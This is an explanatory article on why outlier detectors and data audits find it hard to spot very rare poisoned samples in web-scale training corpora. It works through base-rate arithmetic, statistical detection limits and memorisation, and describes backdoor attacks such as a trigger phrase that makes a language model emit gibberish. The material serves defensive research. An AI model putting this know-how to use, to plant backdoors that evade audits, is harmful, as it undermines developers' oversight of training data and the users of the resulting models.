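# Why outlier detection and data audits struggle to find very rare poisoned samples in web-scale training data

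## What poisoned samples are and how people look for them

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what a machine learning model learns. Each such example is called a poisoned sample, or poison for short. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjusting it slightly after each batch of predictions. Many image models learn in a broadly similar way from pictures and their captions. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that this text includes personal sites and blog posts, so anyone who can publish a page may end up contributing to the training data.

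NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, which the developer will usually notice because the model's ordinary performance figures drop. Or the attacker may want to change only the model's answers to a handful of chosen inputs. The largest body of work on defences concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a small patch in an image or, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a style of writing.

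Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a backdoor of this kind. They added documents to the training text in which a chosen phrase came just before a run of random words. The trained models responded normally to ordinary prompts but wrote gibberish when the phrase was added at the end. The team chose gibberish because it does little damage and they could measure it as soon as the first stage of training was over. A developer who tests such a model without knowing the phrase will see nothing wrong, and Souly and colleagues warn that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason. This is why people try to catch the poison earlier, in the training data.

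### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned samples in a dataset, and the poisoning rate is their share of all samples. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the rate as M / (M + N), where M is the number of poisoned samples and N the number of clean ones. Much of the literature gives only the rate, but the same rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned samples, depending on the size of the dataset.

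| Poisoning rate | Poisons in one million documents | Poisons in one billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.00016% | 1.6 | 1,600 |

The three rates come from real experiments. Huang and colleagues report that attacks on ordinary image classifiers have generally needed a rate of at least 1 percent, but that 0.01 percent is enough for models that learn to match images with captions. The smallest rate comes from Souly and colleagues, who poisoned their largest model with 250 documents. It is a share of tokens (the word fragments that language models read), not of documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they made up 420,000 of about 260 billion training tokens. For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens. These figures equal the share of documents only if the poisoned documents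 are about as long as the rest. If they are longer than average, their share of documents is smaller.

An attacker has to produce a certain number of poisoned samples, and a defender has to find them at whatever rate they occur in the corpus. If the corpus grows tenfold while that number stays the same, the rate falls to a tenth.

### Four ways of looking

Defences against poisoning can act before, during or after training. Those that act during training often try to reduce the effect of poisoned samples without identifying them. Detection methods fall into four groups.

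Outlier detectors score each sample by how much it differs from the rest of the data and, in Huang and colleagues' formulation, flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. They usually compare representations, the lists of numbers a trained network uses internally to describe its inputs, because two images can show the same thing while sharing almost no pixels. This method assumes, as NIST notes, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. The difference must also stand out from the ordinary variation among clean samples, which is very large in web data.

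A second group of methods checks content against rules, lists or classifiers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, give typical examples: blocklists of web addresses, limits on document length and repetition, and a small model that grades text quality. Developers designed most of these checks to remove junk as part of a curation pipeline, the automatic steps that turn a web crawl into a training corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, observe that these pipelines use a document's surface quality as a guide to its content, a shortcut that is reasonable for spam but doubtful for deliberately crafted text.

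Another way to look for poisoned samples is to have a person or a language model read them and judge whether they belong. Graf and colleagues call modern training sets "beyond what humans can scrutinize". At one minute per document, one person would need about eight working years to read a million documents, and eight thousand to read a billion. A language model reads much faster. For a related task, Zhang and colleagues had three people label 766 Reddit posts for toxicity, checked language models against those labels, and then had a model label several hundred thousand posts. Toxicity, however, is visible in the text. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore (2026)*, a study of poisoned summarisation models, treats manual inspection as unreliable even for the much smaller datasets that developers use to refine a finished model, because attackers make their samples look benign. A poisoned image may even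 have a correct caption, which researchers call a clean-label poison, so looking for mismatches between picture and caption won't reveal it.

The last group of methods starts from the trained model and works backwards. NIST lists several: trigger reconstruction, which searches for an input pattern that reliably sets off a suspicious response; model inspection, which examines the network for signs of tampering; and poison forensics, which traces a known attack to the samples responsible. Working from the model is sometimes the only option. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from poisoned language models, assumes a defender who has the model but not its training data, perhaps because the attacker has deleted the poisons.

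In practice, people combine the groups. Huang and colleagues scored a large collection of captioned images with an outlier detector, then checked the highest-ranked ones by hand. A data audit, in which people or software search a corpus for content that should not be there, may use any of the first three.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples, of which 10 are poisons, and a detector ranks all of them from most to least suspicious. The first 100 places go to clean samples. Nine poisons come next. The tenth poison sits further down, with 999 clean samples above it in all. The person running the detector sets the threshold just below the ninth poison, and the result looks like this:

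| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean samples | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Three measures follow from the table, with the formulas that Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out for any test that sorts things into two classes:

- Recall is the share of all poisons that the detector flags: 9 / 10, or 90 percent.
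- The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake: 100 / 9,990, or 1 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisons: 9 / 109, or about 8 percent.

Although the first two figures look excellent, the third is closer to what an auditor would experience, since eleven of every twelve flagged samples are clean. Plain accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector sorts correctly, is no help because it is 99 percent here, and a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.9 percent.

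AUC summarizes a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a random poison above a random clean sample. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example contains 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 pairs of one poison and one clean sample. The clean sample ranks higher in 9 × 100 + 999 = 1,899 of them, so the AUC is 1 − 1,899 / 99,900, or 0.98. Despite this high AUC, the 100 samples ranked most suspicious include no poisons, and an auditor would have to check 1,009 samples to find all ten poisons, at a precision of 1 percent.

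This happens because the metrics have different denominators. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026), which deals with anomalies in changing networks, explains that the false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of normal cases. When there are thousands of normal cases for each anomaly, even many false alarms hardly move the rate, so AUC stays high. Precision divides correct flags by all flags, so the same false alarms lower it much more. Saito and Rehmsmeier demonstrate the effect with 20 cases. When they hold recall at 60 percent and the false positive rate at 40 percent but reduce the positives from ten to five, precision drops from 60 percent to 33 percent.

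*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) puts the relation in one line. If *p* is the share of positives, here the poisoning rate, then

Precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate).

When *p* is 0.1 percent, this gives the 8 percent shown in the table. If *p* falls to 0.01 percent and the recall and false positive rate stay the same, precision drops below 1 percent. If 0.00016 percent of a billion documents are poisoned, the detector would catch 1,440 of the 1,600 poisons but also flag about ten million clean documents, so roughly one flag in 7,000 would be a poison. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about poison in the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber real ones unless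 the false positive rate is extremely low, and alerts are best used to decide what to investigate further.

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged sample. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for removing poisons before training, had a mean recall of 98.4 percent and a mean false positive rate of 5.4 percent over 19 poisoned datasets. Recall has to be read alongside the false positive rate, because a filter can always raise its recall by removing more of the corpus. If the same rates held in the example of 10,000 samples, the filter would flag all or nearly all of the ten poisons and about 540 clean samples. A developer who deletes every flagged sample loses about a twentieth of the data, which may be acceptable. The false positives are a much bigger problem for someone who has to read every flagged sample or wants to know whether an attack took place.

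### What the defender does not know

In the worked example, somebody knew there were ten poisoned samples, which is unrealistic. Huang and colleagues describe a more typical defender, who has all the data and full control over training but does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target (the output the attacker wants) or which samples are poisoned. Outside an experiment, the defender also does not know whether any samples are poisoned.

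A defender who knew the trigger could search for it like a word in a text file. Knowing the target would narrow the search to samples that mention or depict it, and knowing the number of poisons would help the defender set the threshold. When that number is unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the average and spread of the scores, or removing a fixed percentage of the data. Both methods are workable, but the defender still wouldn't know how many poisons remain. Recall is the share of all poisons that a search finds, so nobody can calculate it for a real corpus whose poisons are unknown. If a search finds nothing, the corpus may be clean or the search may have failed.

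*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* distinguishes defenders who hold the training data from those who receive only a finished model, with no record of what it was trained on. The second group cannot score, filter or read the training samples, so they have to judge the model by its behaviour.

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their samples first, and defenders can then inspect the dataset and the trained model and adapt. This is a real advantage, but it helps most when defenders have some idea what to look for. NIST judges that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

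Several kinds of evidence help show how hard it is to find very rare poisoned samples, and under what conditions. Mathematical results can establish what a detector can or cannot do with a small group in a large dataset if the data meet certain assumptions, which web data may not. Research on memorisation, in which a model fits a particular example that it would get wrong had the example been absent from training, can explain why a few samples affect a model at all, though much of it has nothing to do with attackers. Controlled poisoning experiments can vary the number of poisoned samples and measure the effect, mostly on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers testing detectors can measure recall because they planted the poisons themselves, but for the same reason their results apply most safely to poisons of that type. Studies of real corpora can prove that unwanted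 material is present, but not that a corpus is clean. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data can identify the samples responsible, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour or recovered the trigger.

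## What statistics says about finding a tiny group in a huge dataset

If a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues planted, the poisoning rate is 0.000025 percent, or one document in four million. Statisticians have studied problems of this kind for decades, usually in data on genes, telescope images or computer logs. Their results give conditions under which a detector can find a small group, but most of these results assume much tidier data than the web provides.

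### False alarms when one document in four million is poisoned

In the earlier example of a billion documents, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag about 10 million clean ones. Even if it caught 99 percent of the 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 40,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. One person would need about eighty working years to read all the flagged documents.

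For half the flags to be right, the detector must flag no more clean documents than poisons:

false positive rate × 999,999,750 = 0.99 × 250

Suppose a dataset of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the clean documents. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 2.5 in 10 million, which is 40,000 times lower. Raising recall from 99 to 100 percent would add only two or three correct flags, while halving the 1 percent false positive rate would remove five million wrong ones. To check that a detector meets the target, a tester would need about 40 million documents known to be clean to expect ten false positives, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

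In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made the same calculation for software that monitors computers for break-ins. The example is a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate, or share of records that belong to an intrusion, is 2 in 100,000. If the software catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. At 70 percent recall, 58 percent are still real. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concludes that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and cites research on power station and paper mill operators suggesting that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are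 false.

The base rate in the billion-document corpus is 80 times lower than in Axelsson's network. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The base rate also falls when a corpus grows while the number of poisoned documents stays the same.

An auditor can lower the false positive rate by combining detectors. Suppose four detectors each have 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, and the auditor reads only documents flagged by all four. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, 240 poisoned documents and only ten clean ones would remain. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless page of serial numbers may trigger all four detectors for the same reason.

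### How far apart the two groups must be

Whether any detector can reach such a low false positive rate depends on how much the poisons differ from the clean samples. Detectors that compare representations treat each sample as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the representation. The clean samples form a large cloud of points and the poisons a small one. Detection depends on the size of the shift Δ, the distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to σ, the standard deviation (typical spread) of the samples along a single direction.

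Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, prove a lemma about detectors that do not know where the poisons lie. Such a detector finds the direction in which the whole dataset varies most, then scores each sample by its distance from the overall average along that direction. Let ε be the poisoning rate, and suppose that neither cloud has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

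Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

then there is a cut-off with less than a share ε of the clean samples beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisons inside it. A detector that used this cut-off would find nearly all the poisons, and more than half its flags would be right.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the poisons pull the direction of greatest variation towards the line between the two centres. A group that makes up a share ε of the data adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along that line. Under the lemma's condition, this comes to nearly 6σ² when ε is small. The variance within the clouds is at most σ², so the direction of greatest variation must lie fairly close to the line.

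The poisons must then lie further out along this direction than almost all the clean samples. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality here. For data with any distribution, at most 1/m² of the samples lie more than m standard deviations from the average. To keep the share of clean samples beyond the cut-off below ε, the detector has to set the cut-off about 1/√ε standard deviations from the average, and the poisons have to lie even further out. Both steps make the required shift grow as the poisoning rate falls.

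| Poisoning rate | Shift that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |
| 0.00016% | about 1,900σ |
| 0.000025% | about 4,900σ |

The first and last rows can correspond to the same number of poisoned samples. In the small image dataset on which Tran and colleagues tested their method, 250 poisoned samples make up 5 percent of one class. In a billion documents, 250 poisoned samples are one in four million, the rate in the last row.

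Poisons may still be separable if the shift is smaller than the lemma requires. The shift actually needed is usually much smaller, because Chebyshev's inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution of data. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016 percent, it puts the cut-off about 790 standard deviations from the mean, whereas 4.8 would be enough for data that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Tran and colleagues also describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary. The table therefore gives the distance at which success is certain under weak assumptions, and a detector's failure below that distance does not show that detection is impossible.

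Every real detector has to estimate the direction from a finite dataset, which adds a further condition. Tran and colleagues require the number of samples *n* to be at least of the order of *d* ln *n* / ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions and ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying both sides by ε shows that the number of poisons must be at least of the order of *d* ln *n*. With 1,024 dimensions and a billion samples, *d* ln *n* is about 21,000. Unless the constant in front of it is very small, the guarantee does not cover 250 poisons, however large their shift.

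### Why the same 250 poisons fade as the dataset grows

The added variance shrinks when a dataset grows but the number of poisons stays fixed. If *k* is the poison count, then ε is *k*/*n*, and the poisons add about *k*Δ²/*n* to the variance along their line, so ten times as much clean data cuts the added variance to a tenth.

A small addition would still be visible if the rest of the data varied by the same amount in every direction. But a detector has to estimate the variance from a limited sample, and in a space with many dimensions, some direction will always show more variation than the others by chance. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out how large a real excess must be to stand out from this chance variation. They studied the spiked covariance model, in which the true variance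 is 1 in all but a few directions.

When there are no special directions at all, the largest variance in the sample approaches (1 + √(*d*/*n*))². A direction whose true variance is larger than the rest changes this value only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(*d*/*n*). Below that threshold, the largest sample variance settles at the same value as if the special direction did not exist. In terms of poisons, the condition for visibility is roughly

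*k*Δ² / σ² > √(*dn*).

For representations with 1,024 dimensions and 250 poisons with a shift of 10σ, the left side is 250 × 100 = 25,000, whatever the size of the dataset. The right side reaches 25,000 when *n* is about 610,000, so this method can detect the poisons only in datasets smaller than that.

| Samples | √(*dn*) | Smallest visible shift for 250 poisons | Poisons needed at a shift of 10σ |
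|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 6.4σ | 101 |
| 610,000 | 25,000 | 10σ | 250 |
| 1 million | 32,000 | 11σ | 320 |
| 1 billion | 1,012,000 | 64σ | 10,100 |

The last column rises much more slowly than the number of samples, so the poisoning rate at which a group becomes visible falls from about 0.1 percent in the first row to 0.001 percent in the last row. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the data, a larger dataset would make the attack easier to see. A larger dataset helps hide the attack only if the number of poisons can stay the same or grow more slowly than the square root of the dataset's size.

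Baik and colleagues proved their theorem for data made of complex numbers and conjectured that the threshold is the same for real numbers. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) applies the threshold to clusters of real-valued data. It still assumes normally distributed noise that is equal in all directions, and the formula describes the limit where the numbers of samples and dimensions both grow large.

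#### Distance from the centre

A simpler detector would ignore directions and flag the samples furthest from the centre of the data, but it does no better in the worked case. A clean sample's squared distance from the centre, measured in units of σ², is the sum of 1,024 squared random numbers. It averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of 10σ adds 100, so poisoned samples average 1,124. Only about half the poisoned samples lie beyond that point, and so do about 15,500 of every million clean ones.

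The same shift would be obvious to a detector that measured only the right direction. In that direction, only about one normally distributed clean sample in a billion lies more than 6σ out on the poisons' side, while the poisons cluster around 10σ. When a detector adds up all the directions, random variation in the other 1,023 hides this difference. Tran and colleagues saw a similar overlap between clean and poisoned samples in a real image classifier when they compared the lengths of the representations.

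*Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau, 2015) examines small shifts in an unknown direction. If the shift stays under a fixed bound, no test can reliably detect a second group among *n* samples unless the group's share of the data is at least of the order of 1/√*n*. For a billion documents, this means about 32,000 poisoned ones, and the number of dimensions raises the requirement further.

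#### Comparing samples with each other

Poisons made for one attack often resemble each other, and a detector can look for this resemblance directly. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) reviews a known result that two samples from the same group are closer together than two from different groups once Δ²/σ² exceeds √(*d* ln *n*) by a large enough constant factor. Going from a million to a billion samples raises this requirement by only 22 percent, whereas the squared shift needed by the variance method becomes 32 times as large. A fixed number of poisons therefore becomes much harder to find in a growing dataset for methods that rely on variance, but a detector that compares samples in pairs largely avoids this problem. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, because a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

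Pairwise comparison has another advantage when the clean data contain many groups, as web data do. Carpentier and Verzelen point out that if there are more groups than dimensions, the variance may carry no information about them. In their example, the group centres sit in opposite pairs, one pair on each axis, so the data vary equally in every direction even if the groups are far apart.

Their own theorem suggests that other efficient methods would not do much better than pairwise comparison in this example. If a billion documents were split into four million groups of 250 with randomly placed centres, a broad class of algorithms would need Δ²/σ² to be at least about √*d*, ignoring slowly growing factors. When this class fails, researchers take it as good evidence that no fast algorithm works, though Carpentier and Verzelen note that a general conjecture to that effect was recently disproved.

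### Knowing that poison is present and knowing which samples it is

A defender can sometimes tell that a dataset contains poison even when the poisoned samples differ too little from clean ones to be identified individually, because many weak signs can add up to strong evidence.

The statistician John Tukey proposed judging a whole body of tests by comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance, and called this higher criticism. In his example, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is pleased to find that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extended the method by trying every significance level over a wide range and keeping the one with the largest excess over chance.

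*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) tests higher criticism on simulated sets of a million scores. In half the simulations, all the scores come from a standard normal distribution. In the other half, 0.1 percent of them, about 1,000 scores, come from the same distribution shifted upward by two standard deviations. The method clearly separates the two cases, and the number of scores above 3 shows why. Chance produces about 1,350 such scores, give or take 37, and the shifted group adds about 159. That increase is more than four times the usual random variation, which is enough to detect that the group exists. But only about one in ten of the scores above 3 belongs to the group, so someone who knows it exists still can't tell which scores belong to it.

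The simulation uses the rare-and-weak model. Each sample has a single score. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned scores follow the same distribution moved up by a fixed amount, the shift. This is easier than the earlier problems because the defender already knows what to measure. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits Yuri Ingster with finding the smallest shift at which anyone can detect the group, and Jin with independently rediscovering it.

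In these papers, the group's share of the data is *n*^(−β) and the shift is √(2*r* ln *n*), where *n* is the number of samples. A larger β means a rarer group, and a larger *r* means a stronger signal. For 250 poisoned samples in a billion, β is 0.734. For a given β, each goal has its own boundary, the value of *r* above which it becomes achievable.

| Goal | Boundary for *r* | Shift for 250 in a million | Shift for 250 in a billion |
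|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a group is present | β − ½ | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Find many members with few false flags | β | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Find nearly all members with no false flags | 1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Find every member with no false flags | (1 + √(1 − β))² | 8.6 | 9.8 |

The boundary in the first row applies when β is between ½ and ¾, as it is in both columns. The two middle goals are easy to confuse with the last, which requires a perfect list. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) derives the boundary in that final row. If the list may miss a few members, the required shift falls from 9.8 to 6.4. *Phase Transitions in Genome-wide Association Studies and Categorical Variable Screenings* (2019) proves this lower boundary for a problem in genetics and extends it to this model.

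These shifts grow slowly with the dataset. A thousandfold increase in clean samples raises each by 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations, while the shift for the variance method rises from 11 to 64. Dataset size alone is therefore a modest obstacle for a defender who already has a good score.

The boundaries are exact only as the dataset becomes infinitely large, so they are approximate for a billion samples. Suppose the shift is 3.1 and the defender counts the samples that score above 6. One clean sample should score that high by chance, and the poisons add half a sample on average, too few to notice. With a shift of 4, they would add about six, and the excess would be clear. With a shift of 5.5, a cut-off of 5.5 would catch 125 poisons and 19 clean samples, a precision of 87 percent. To reach 99 percent recall with half the flagged samples poisoned, as in the base-rate calculation, a detector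 would need a shift of about 7.4.

When a group is this rare, nearly all the evidence lies in the few most extreme scores. Donoho and Jin's method outperforms checking only the highest score when the group is larger, but for 250 poisons in a billion samples, both methods need the poisons' scores to be shifted by 3.1 standard deviations. Detection therefore depends on how often clean samples have extreme scores.

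### What changes when the data come from the web

The normal distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Suppose a billion clean samples each have a score, and a detector flags any score more than five standard deviations from the average. If the scores are normally distributed, it flags about 570 clean samples. If they follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and somewhat heavier tails, it flags about 850,000. For any distribution with the same average and standard deviation, the limit given by Chebyshev's inequality is 40 million. A developer who summarised the scores by those two numbers therefore couldn't tell these cases apart.

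Heavier tails also raise the boundaries in the rare-and-weak model. By Donoho and Jin's formula, detecting that 250 poisons are present in a billion samples requires a shift of 6.8 standard deviations with Laplace scores, compared with 3.1 with Gaussian scores. A defender who looked only at the highest Laplace scores would need 10.7. Listing every poison and no clean samples requires 18.6 instead of 9.8, by Gao and Stoev's formula. For still heavier tails, in which the frequency of extreme values falls off only as a power of their size, Gao and Stoev find no sharp boundary for methods that flag everything above a threshold.

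Such tails are common in real data. Donoho and Jin mention that certain measurements of how brightness changes at a given scale in natural images have heavier tails than a Laplace distribution. Web text contains tables, machine-generated lists, rare languages, code, and scanning errors, and there is little reason to expect its scores to have lighter tails.

The defender also has to know what the clean distribution is. In their review, Donoho and Jin describe a genetics problem in which the scores of genes unrelated to a disease did not follow the distribution that theory predicted. After correcting the scores for one leukaemia dataset, they calculated the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance. Simulations with normally distributed scores gave about 1 in 20,000. Using the real data, shuffled to destroy any true signal, as the reference gave about 1 in 100. Both results suggest a real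 effect, but they differ by a factor of 200. The auditor of a web corpus has a harder task, because the reference must be accurate to a few parts in ten million, and nobody can supply a copy of the web known to be free of poison.

A second difficulty is that the web's odd samples come in groups. The long tail consists of the many kinds of example that are each rare in a dataset. Most are harmless and many are useful for training, so a developer cannot simply delete them all. The formulas above apply equally to harmless and poisoned groups. If 10,000 pages in a rare dialect have a shift of 10σ, they add forty times as much variance along the line of their shift as 250 poisons with the same shift add along theirs, and a detector that looks for the direction of greatest variation will find the dialect. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on poisons differing from clean samples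 by much more than clean samples differ from each other.

The samples in a web corpus do not all come from one clean distribution, with or without an attacker. This is a bigger problem for testing whether any poisons are present than for finding individual ones. Higher criticism tests whether all the samples come from one clean distribution, so a sensitive test would report an unusual group in every large corpus. The auditor would then have to find the group's members and read them to learn whether they were poisoned.

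The base-rate calculation still holds despite all these difficulties, because it uses only the recall, the false positive rate and the poisoning rate, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. The spectral lemma also holds for data of any shape, provided that σ covers all the variation among clean samples. In web data that variation includes the long tail, so σ may be large and a given poison's shift small relative to it. A fixed number of poisons still becomes diluted as the dataset grows, since the formula for the added variance does not require normal distributions. The limit of 610,000 samples and the shifts of 3.1, 5.5 and 9.8 do assume normal distributions, and the Laplace results suggest that these shifts are too low for web data.

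These results don't prove that rare poisons are undetectable, because each concerns a particular way of measuring the samples. The same poisons can have a small shift on one measurement and a huge one on another. For example, documents that share a strange phrase may look ordinary in a representation of their subject but stand out in a count of that phrase. A defender who doesn't know the phrase can try many measurements, though each one adds false positives. If a defender tries a million unrelated measurements and still wants no more than 2.5 false positives per 10 million clean documents in total, the cut-off for each measurement must rise. With normally distributed scores, it rises from 5.0 to 7.2 standard deviations, a small increase for such a broad search. With Laplace-distributed scores, it rises from 10.3 to 20 standard deviations.

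## Why deep networks learn from examples they see only a few times

As clean data accumulate around a fixed number of poisoned samples, those samples have less effect on the statistics that an outlier detector uses. Their effect on a trained network does not shrink in the same way, because networks can learn a lot from examples they have seen only a few times. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that image and text classifiers typically reach 95 to 100 percent accuracy on their training data, even when they reach only 50 to 80 percent on new data. The classifiers must therefore have fitted many labels, including wrong ones, that they could not have worked out from the other examples. Feldman argues that on some kinds of data no learner can come close to the best possible accuracy without such fitting, which textbooks usually treat as a fault.

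### What a learner loses by ignoring rare examples

In this argument, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, a few common and most rare. The learner has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is, and it often cannot label a subpopulation's members correctly until it has trained on at least one of them.

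In a dataset of *n* samples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such an example comes from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/*n* of all data, more of its kind will probably turn up after training, so learning its label improves accuracy. If the subpopulation is far rarer, learning the label gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. The best policy is to fit every such example, because ignoring a useful one reduces accuracy, while fitting a useless one does little harm.

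Feldman turns this into an inequality that holds for any learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong.

The factor τ₁ is the frequency one should expect a subpopulation to have after seeing it exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E means the average. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once with probability *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1), so the fraction is an average of α weighted by that probability.

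Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 samples, and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item is a tenth as common as the first. About 17 percent of the samples are then the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error, where *n* is the number of samples. Getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these samples is right one time in ten, so it loses about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15 percent. This loss depends on the long tail of rare subpopulations. If hardly any subpopulations had frequencies near 1/*n*, a learner could safely ignore samples that are the only one of their kind.

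This argument mostly holds even when some labels are wrong. In a common subpopulation, the correctly labelled pictures outweigh a mislabelled one. But if a picture is the only one of its kind, no other example contradicts its label, and the learner does best to fit that label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. Poisoned samples that share a trigger are similar because they form a small subpopulation whose labels all agree.

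### Measuring memorisation by leaving examples out

Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as the change in the model's prediction on it when the example is left out:

mem = P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it).

The probabilities are over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. If a network labels a photograph correctly in 95 percent of runs that include it and 20 percent of runs that don't, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.75.

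Measuring this directly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs far fewer. They trained each network on a random 70 percent of the data, then used the same set of runs to compare, for every image, the networks trained on it with those that were not. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

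About 32 percent of the ImageNet images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training data lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, and the highly memorised images included ambiguous and mislabelled ones as well as unusual ones.

In a second, sharper test of the theory, Feldman and Zhang used the same runs to find pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the data, lowered accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounts for nearly the whole loss.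 As the theory predicts, each memorised image had mainly helped with the few test images that resembled it. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates from the same series of photographs, an accident of how people assembled the dataset, but more than 80 percent of the pairs had weaker links and mostly just looked alike. MNIST, whose digits vary much less, had only 35 pairs.

These are image datasets with one label per picture, and most are much cleaner than a web crawl. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that accurate learners must memorise lone examples, but says it is unclear how closely the proof's setting resembles typical datasets.

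Poisoned samples are hard to filter out because a harmful rare example can look the same as a useful one. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled samples as statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare subpopulations. A filter that removes atypical samples will therefore remove some of both. Removing only one sample in a thousand may hardly change average accuracy, but accuracy will drop on the rarest subpopulations, where a single example can matter. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine rare features they have memorised to handle new combinations, so the filter may also reduce accuracy on those combinations.

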